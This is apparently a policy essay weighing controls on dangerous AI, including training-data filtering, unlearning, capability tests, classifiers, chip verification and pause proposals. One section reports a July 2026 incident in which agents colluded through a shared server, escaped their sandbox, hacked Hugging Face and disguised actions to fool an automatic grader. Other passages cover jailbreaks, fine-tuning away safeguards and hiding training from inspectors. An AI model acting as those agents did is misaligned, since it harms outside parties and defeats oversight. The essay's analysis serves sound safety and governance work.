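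Hazardous text may be worth keeping in the training data even when a developer can find it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on hazardous knowledge in language models, uses the usual term "dual-use" for knowledge that is valuable to science but dangerous if misused. Gene therapists use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, and some of what they know could also help someone make a virus more harmful. The overlap is nearly complete in computer security, where engineers and intruders need to find the same flaws, whether to repair them or to exploit them. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company then used the same ability to help with the repair, by having its own models search its infrastructure for weaknesses.

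### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove the subject from its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, each run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the number used for DeepSeek-V3. As a proxy for real weapons knowledge, they used a published collection of papers and test questions on related biology that is fairly harmless in itself.

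The filter had two stages. A program compared each document with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and it passed about 92 per cent of the pretraining collection without further review. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

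The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, with no measurable loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a small, chosen set of text, in this case the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually defeat safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business might do for harmless reasons, also failed to restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid the best alternative method.

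The result looks less impressive when expressed in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such fine-tuning run would cost less than $100 in chip time. Their estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Obtaining the text could be the larger obstacle, because the proxy collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how good such a collection would have to be.

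Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. An AI system that can search the web could find such material itself, so filtering protects least where the dangerous information is easy to look up. The researchers point out that a person could read the same pages without a model, which limits the extra danger. This argument is weaker for a very capable model, which could explain the material and combine it with other sources.

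Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, can cover part of this gap. It stopped the models from using the abstracts even though the abstracts contained the answers. Filtering and circuit breaking together did better across the range of attacks than either did alone, but no combination of safeguards withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

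Rathi and Radford removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because their models, which had up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small for a test of dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use on frontier models.

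Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. The protection was uneven, with most of the loss in a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance for about $80 at most. This low cost matters more than it would for a chatbot that stays on a company's servers, because developers usually publish the weights of biological models like these.

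Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 describes how little a filtered model knows when training ends, while Maiwald and colleagues' $80 is the cost of teaching it afterwards. A company that keeps its weights secret benefits from filtering, because a customer who gets past its other safeguards can learn less from the model, and it need not worry much about outsiders retraining the model. Filtering gives a government worried about published weights much less protection, since it would be relying on would-be attackers to lack data and skill.

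Some dangers do not come from what a model knows. Studies of filtering toxic language out of training data have had disappointing results, and in some tests models trained on cleaner data were easier to provoke into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but fails for general tendencies, which a model can show without specialized knowledge. A tendency to cheat on tasks or to break out of a test environment would be one of these general tendencies. None of these experiments tried to remove hacking skill, which draws heavily on the programming knowledge that customers pay for.

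### Removing knowledge after pretraining

Unlearning removes knowledge from a model that already has it. It is attractive because the developer does not have to repeat months of pretraining. In a common method called representation misdirection, the developer runs dangerous and harmless text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the dangerous text produces meaningless internal signals while the harmless text produces the same signals as before. A cruder method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.

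The knowledge tends to come back quickly. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning removes it. Rathi and Radford likewise conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pretraining.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) compared unlearning with methods that act earlier. It again used medicine as the unwanted subject, and measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives the results for models with about one billion weights. Its last column shows the damage to biology, the neighbouring subject the model was meant to retain, as an increase in the model's error.

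| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 | 0.44 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 | 0.59 |

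Unlearning added little protection at any model size the researchers tried, between 1.3 and 1.5 times that of filtering alone. At one billion weights, it also did the most damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the kind of side effect that *Mark, Don't Erase* warns about.

In the most durable method, suppression during pretraining, the developer follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one step in the opposite direction (gradient ascent) on medical documents. Its advantage over filtering rose from a factor of 3 in the smallest models to 20 in the largest. On medical exam questions, however, its advantage over filtering words and phrases had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks.

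Even with a factor of 20, an attacker needs very little compute. The 2.09 million tokens are about one ten-thousandth of what the model read during pretraining, and processing them takes roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A single H100 would finish in under a minute at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, though a real attacker would also spend time finding settings that work. Larger models would require more compute. But the method would have to multiply the required compute by 20 several more times before the expense alone deterred a determined group. Developers also can apply the method only to models they have not yet trained.

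Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to control access to it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines a subject to a chosen part of the weights, which the developer can delete. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. Maiwald and colleagues note that a developer could use it to get two models from one training run, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes attaching a mark to hazardous sentences during training, then teaching the model to discuss their content only when the mark is present. Both methods suit a company that runs its own models, but anyone who stole the full version would have all the knowledge, and anyone with the weights of a marked model could supply the mark.

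### Stopping when a capability appears

A developer could also train without restrictions, test the model at intervals and stop if it showed a dangerous ability. This would be far narrower than a broad suspension, because each run would stop only on evidence about that run. Amodei's proposed law depends on tests of this kind. Deciding whether to stop means relying on both passes and failures, but failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than passing is that it has one.

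Many tests measure something safer or simpler than the real danger. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice biology questions with four options, so random guessing should score 25 per cent. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, and they had to discard many questions to get a fairer measure. Even a fair test of facts would not measure whether a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. The researchers also warn that an attempt to draw out a hidden ability sets only a lower bound on that ability, because a better attempt might succeed.

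The tests that preceded the July break-in had different faults. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a flawed program. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. If all 198 were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 78 per cent, and a rule that stopped training at 80 per cent would never take effect.

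Test results also depend on how long a model may work and what help it has. OpenAI let its models reason far more than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for ways out of the test environment. A short test would have missed much of this behavior. Most tests also examine one model at a time, but in OpenAI's tests models worked together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined those tests for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the models had together reached results that equally capable models probably could not have reached alone.

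A model may even interfere with the record of its own test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that a model had successfully disguised, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the models' written reasoning showed that they were trying to mislead an automatic grader rather than a human reader. However, a law that relied on automatic grading would be vulnerable to the same deception.

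When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A government could similarly stop a training run whenever tests failed to rule out a danger. The weaker the tests, the more runs this rule would stop. If no test could rule out the danger in any large model, the rule would stop the same runs as a broad suspension.

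The trigger also comes late, because a model's weights already contain an ability by the time a test detects it, and someone then has to secure or delete those weights. Further post-training can add abilities after the test. A realistic hacking test also requires giving the model tools and a computer to attack, which is safe only if the model cannot escape the test environment.

### Classifiers, identity checks and restricted release

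After training a model, a company that keeps the weights private can control how people use it. It can use classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that read a customer's request or the main model's answer and block what looks dangerous. It can also give the model standing instructions, or have a second model review its riskier actions before they take effect. These controls are relatively precise because they stop particular requests and leave ordinary work alone.

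Some of the best recent evidence that targeted controls help comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. After the July incident, the company measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assigned task. With the instructions and software that surround the model in OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI's review model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July transcripts tested. It is harder to stop people who deliberately look for ways around such safeguards. Rathi and Radford say that jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's defences, still defeat even classifiers and are easy to find.

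Identity checks let a company treat a hospital's security engineer differently from an anonymous customer. This makes classifiers more useful, because the same dangerous-looking request may be legitimate work from one person and an attack from another. But a check confirms only that the user holds the right credentials. In the July incident, the models entered other companies' services partly by using real users' credentials that they had found exposed on the internet. A person could get access to a restricted model the same way.

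Restricted release cuts the number of users more sharply. In 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI chose a staged release for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level of its own cyber capability scale. According to the company's announcements, a limited group of organisations received access first, in September, and paying customers were to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use the full capabilities.

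Both releases gave defenders a head start that lasts until someone else offers a similar model without the restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models with published weights were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and Maiwald and colleagues described a gap of a few months in 2026. A company cannot lengthen that gap by keeping its own restrictions in place longer.

None of these measures can control a model whose weights have been published or stolen. Classifiers, identity checks and access lists run on the company's servers, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. Refusals that a developer trains into the model are part of the weights, but fine-tuning removes them with little compute.

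Controls on customers don't restrict the company itself, whose researchers often use models months before release and without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's July incident shows why this internal use matters. Anthropic has begun to address it by delaying its staff's full use of one frontier model.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out long tasks by itself. OpenAI was testing these agents internally on ExploitGym and had switched off its classifiers to measure the models' full hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller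 part.

OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but it let them fetch software packages through a shared internal server. Agents had begun to misuse that server in training two months earlier. On 12 May one agent left a message there asking for a file it lacked, and others later found messages on the server and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

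More warnings followed on 27 June, when a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage, and investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known flaws and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were communicating through the new server and had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to notice several signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

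Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments to help the rest even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. The agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four of its private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers within 13 hours of first running commands on one machine. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

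No human asked for the attack. The immediate cause was a set of apparently impossible tasks, which made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and when no honest solution existed, the agents kept looking for another way to pass. OpenAI describes this as a search for answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI also found that some of its earlier training had rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned environment, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

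The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They focused on the week of the attack and did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or of its repairs.

Safer customer access could not have prevented this harm, since no customer was involved. A rule requiring tests before release would not have helped either, because the damage happened during such a test. The incident therefore weakens any claim that controls on release and use can replace a suspension. It gives much less support to the claim that nothing narrower than a suspension would have worked, because OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, cut the agents off from the shared server or ended the test on 27 June.

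OpenAI has since tightened its network controls and extended the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI was assessing its own fix and already knew what to look for. Staff also have to act on alerts, and an alert in June led to no action. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 25 July OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it. This suspension targeted models with a known fault, and OpenAI could impose it because it had evidence about those particular models.

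The table sets the controls side by side. "Readiness" refers to use on frontier models at the end of 2026.

| Control | Target | Best evidence | Known gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Knowledge of a dangerous subject | O'Brien and colleagues: filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Information supplied later; cheap fine-tuning by anyone with the data; harmful tendencies | Most leading companies use basic filters; public tests of strict ones cover only small models |
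| Suppression during pretraining | The same | Glarou and Jaggi: 20 times the resistance of filtering alone | Still cheap to undo; tested only on medicine | Research on models of up to one billion weights |
| Unlearning | Knowledge already in a model | Glarou and Jaggi: at most 1.5 times the resistance of filtering alone | Fine-tuning restores the knowledge quickly | Usable now, but not durable |
| Capability tests that stop training | Any ability that a test can detect | OpenAI: tests without safeguards revealed advanced hacking ability | Missed abilities; flawed tasks; harm during the test | Tests are routine, but unproven as a reliable trigger |
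| Classifiers and automatic review | Dangerous requests, answers and actions | OpenAI: review would have flagged most dangerous actions in the July transcripts it tested | Jailbreaks; copied weights; internal work without safeguards | In use |
| Identity checks | Untrusted users | Little public measurement | Stolen credentials; copied weights | Ready for models that a company hosts |
| Restricted or staged release | Wide access to a strong model | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra show that companies can do it | Theft; rival models; use inside the company | In use |
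| Isolation and monitoring of internal work | Harm during training and tests | OpenAI: new monitoring would have raised an alarm a day early | No outside check; staff must act on alerts | OpenAI is still extending it |

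## Controls on computing power, chips and the pace of AI research

Besides restricting what a model learns and who may use it, a government can control the chips that train models or the speed at which a company uses its models to build better ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference. If somebody has already trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and the government has to restrict inference.

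### Why chips are easier to control than software

Advanced AI chips can't be copied in minutes, as datasets and training methods can, and very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML's machines travel in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the company depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article by three professors at the University of California, Berkeley.

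China has probably come closest to making AI chips without foreign help. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told the science magazine Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips. They would have less power over chips that companies already own, though such expensive purchases leave records. Fithian points out that an American business buying $10 million of computer equipment reports it to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction.

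Larger training runs are easier for officials to spot. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 16 weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Those chips cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, which many companies could afford. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A government could hardly overlook a project of that size but might miss 1,000 chips in a rented building.

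### Compute thresholds as triggers and as caps

A compute threshold can be a trigger, which imposes duties on developers whose training runs exceed it, or a cap, which forbids those runs. The EU's AI Act uses a trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

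When a compute threshold only triggers testing, an error does fairly little harm, because the developer of a harmless model just runs some unnecessary tests. A cap would prevent that developer from training the model, so compute needs to match danger much more closely for a cap than for a trigger, and the match is poor.

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are capable reasoning models, yet training each took no more than about half the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's presumption applies. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied are far too small to approach that threshold in any realistic training run, although some of what such models learn concerns viruses. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, which can pass on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

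Developers can also make models more capable after pretraining. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of shifting compute from pretraining to inference depend on where the inference takes place. If a company lets its finished model reason for longer on customers' questions, the answers improve while training compute stays the same. If it uses inference inside the laboratory, for example to produce worked solutions from which the next model learns, lawmakers have to decide whether that inference counts as training.

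Thresholds can also cover too much. A very large training run on weather records would exceed a threshold based on compute alone without giving anyone a dangerous ability. The EU avoids this by applying its rule only to general-purpose models, but the rule still treats a chatbot with strong safeguards the same as one with weak safeguards. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

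Compute thresholds are a sensible way to decide which developers must submit to closer inspection, because a developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, when the model can't yet be tested, and a model can't lower the figure by performing badly on purpose. A threshold is a crude cap on training, since it can block harmless models and allow dangerous ones. A government should use it as a cap only if it has no usable measure of what the models can do.

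### Finding chips and checking what they do

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to find the chips, confirm where they are and determine what they are computing. The first task is mostly accounting. Manufacturers know how many chips they have made, and buyers keep invoices and tax records. The methods are mature, but inspectors would have to apply them in every country that owns many chips and account for smuggled chips. The professors in Mint warn that states might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of chips.

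A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the location to a region, though rarely to a building. The check fails if somebody extracts the key and answers from elsewhere. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and inspectors then learn only that it has stopped responding.

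Location checks on chips use well-understood networking and cryptography, but American law did not yet require them at the end of November 2026. Amodei was then asking Congress to pass three bills on chips, according to thezvi. One of them, the Chip Security bill, would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

Telling training from inference is much harder. Both consist largely of the same multiplications, and an operator could disguise a training run by hiding the data that its chips exchange inside what look like answers to customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says that inspectors would have to achieve at least one of the following before its author would be confident that such checks slowed training substantially:

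- Proof of work or memory. The operator proves that declared tasks account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, which leaves little for hidden training.
- Memory wipes. The system erases the chips' memory every few minutes, so a hidden run keeps losing the changes it has made to the weights.
- Recomputation. A trusted machine repeats the declared calculations and compares the outputs. The comparison must leave less than 0.01 per cent of the capacity for hidden messages.

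The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these levels. Fithian agrees that the tools are still in development, but he is more optimistic because he is concerned with a larger violation. He wants to stop anyone from advancing the frontier, and a training run the size of Astra's is hard to disguise.

These positions are compatible. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100 chips proves that 95 per cent of the chips' work is legitimate and secretly uses the remaining capacity for training. A run that would take four to six months on all the chips would take between about seven and ten years on the hidden 5 per cent. But those 5,000 chips would pass Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. A check that prevents a secret rival to Astra can therefore be useless for enforcing a low cap. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post announcing the taxonomy *How to Catch a GPU*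 (2026), asks whether every such policy has a breakdown point, a training-run size below which states can no longer enforce the policy.

Inspectors could also look for forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how they might read a developer's code for new methods, review the training data, and run classifiers over everything that customers and models write. All of these checks would miss secret data centres. This matters most for AI systems that do research, because running them takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident of detecting them. The classifiers would also scan ordinary customers' private requests.

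Inspectors must find a violation early enough for somebody to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading powers and finds that it lasts only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As that time shortens, the pause requires more monitoring, possibly more than either side will pay for. The paper applies this test to Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China confine training to audited clusters and hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040.

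### Inference-only chips and the hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes building the ban into the chips. Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday are co-authors. Under the plan, which they call a "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run models. Holliday suggests a pause of perhaps ten years. The article in Mint says it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

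Holliday explains in Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires but inference does not. To adjust a model's weights, a chip generally has to work backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to an error, store intermediate results until that calculation is finished, and exchange corrections with thousands of other chips. A designer could omit the circuits for some of these steps or make the steps impractically slow. The designer could also lock the chip to run only models that have passed a safety standard.

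The most restrictive chip design permanently builds the weights of one approved model into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but they have limited commercial appeal because developers replace their frontier models so often. A pause on new models would remove that drawback, so the professors expect the chips to become more attractive.

To make the transition, states would first register the great majority of existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Production of inference-only chips would grow in the meantime, and states would phase out the old chips once there were enough new ones. A few internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep training-capable chips for declared research that others could inspect.

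This order means the plan relies most heavily on workload checks in its early years, when the old chips are still in use and the checks are least developed. Fithian responds that cheating would take an enormous number of chips, and that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. That helps if the aim is to keep anyone from surpassing Astra, but it doesn't prevent smaller runs that use better methods. The professors accept that cheating could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

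An owner of inference-only chips could also use them in a secret training project. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to attempt tasks. Locking the chips to approved models would prevent this, because they could not run the model as training changed it. The owner could still use distillation, generating millions of answers on the chips and training another model on them with a small hidden cluster of old chips. Distillation would spread existing abilities more than it would create new ones.

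Permanent weights on a chip also prevent anyone from retraining the model to fix a fault. If a researcher found a reliable jailbreak in the third year of the pause, operators could add a classifier or change the instructions, but they could not change the model itself without replacing the hardware. Chips that accept only updates from an approved list would avoid this problem, but somebody might bypass the restriction.

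The professors raise other objections to their own plan. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to sustain it, inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and the developers of the approved models could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The paper studies only the case where the United States and China both want a pause, provided that each can confirm the other is complying.

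The hardwired pause is less restrictive than a general ban on AI, since people could keep using approved models cheaply for medicine, programming or anything else. It is still a broad suspension, because the chip blocks a training run whether it would produce a safer model or a weapon. The scientific preserves make the suspension less restrictive, but a researcher would need access to one before starting. The proposal offers a way to enforce a suspension but does not show that a narrower measure is unavailable.

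### Waiting periods before a model helps build its successor

Some proposals would limit how fast AI improves but leave most training lawful. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei lists five elements for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and rules to pace the frontier. The speed limits address recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model helps build a better one. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its own successor without people but may soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

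Under his proposal, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic waits only 14 days, though it may lengthen the delay. Amodei thinks even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

The days in Anthropic's rule are easy to count, but its other terms are harder to apply. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule in full. The rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A company could release a series of small improvements and claim that none of them advances the frontier. It could also call its work safety research, since the rule exempts alignment, security and safety. Better methods for supervising a model often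 make it more useful as well, so even an honest manager would find some projects hard to classify.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14 days or sees a log of which jobs used the new model. The company's six-week training delay has slightly better outside support, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as capability research, but it doesn't propose that the evaluator check Anthropic's present rule.

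The rule may also achieve little even when a company obeys it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that six more generations of AI models separate the start of the loop from dangerous capabilities. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days.

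Both estimates depend on guesses about a process that nobody has observed, but they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The wait also lets testers examine a model before it influences the next one, a benefit that estimates of delay leave out. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says its six-week delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. A waiting period is best seen as time for inspection, and it would need to be considerably longer, or apply to older models too, to slow development much.

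### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would supply some of the missing checks. Under Amodei's September plan, they would work at every frontier developer, verifying safety practices, reporting incidents, and assessing the alignment of both finished models and the training process, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. Evaluators make other rules enforceable, including those covering internal use that tests before public release would miss, but they don't restrict training by themselves.

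Anthropic committed to the arrangement and OpenAI followed. In October Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and estimated a twofold acceleration, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. An outsider could have learned much less from public releases. However, the blog adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi also finds that companies have given less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

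For now, evaluators embedded in a company can embarrass it but can't stop it. They see only what the company records, and those who depend on it for access can lose that access. A law could help by guaranteeing their right of entry and letting them report to a public agency without the company's permission.

### Ceilings on capability

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei's proposed law would have public agencies or licensed private testers test models against capability thresholds, and would let them block training or deployment. This is more targeted than a compute cap because it is based on what the model can do and how well the company protects it. But capability tests have weaknesses, including that models can perform worse in a test than they do elsewhere.

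Anthropic has lobbied for less ambitious controls. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill the company was promoting in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A court could apply those thresholds, but the model's weights would already exist by the time the danger was imminent.

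Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence that developers would agree on among themselves and raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want the first threshold to concern monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow what a model is doing.

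Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a model that gives each one a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would combine it with other tests.

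Perplexity suits pretraining, but much less so models whose ability comes from reinforcement learning or long reasoning. Such a model can become far better at programming while its perplexity stays the same or gets worse. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, admits this weakness and says the measure is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

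The proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaches. Pachocki also did not specify an initial limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A company could therefore technically comply by choosing favourable test text, or by improving its models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, and it may become one. Without a numerical limit and someone to enforce it, it is not yet a control that a government could choose instead of a suspension.

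### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed the most specific domestic rules. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four options that the US government could introduce roughly in order, though it should choose only one of the middle two. They spent most of a week on the proposals and call them tentative.

The simplest control is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. This is a broad suspension, and Lifland and colleagues regard it as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers were real, since a company could set up a friendly firm to do its research.

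Under the next option, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for transparent safety work, leaving no more than 5 per cent for everything else, including secret work on new capabilities. Auditors inside the company would check these percentages. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety work, with limited exceptions, so the auditors would not need to decide whether a project was truly about safety. A company that did capability research under this heading would be giving it to competitors and, unfortunately, possibly to foreign developers too.

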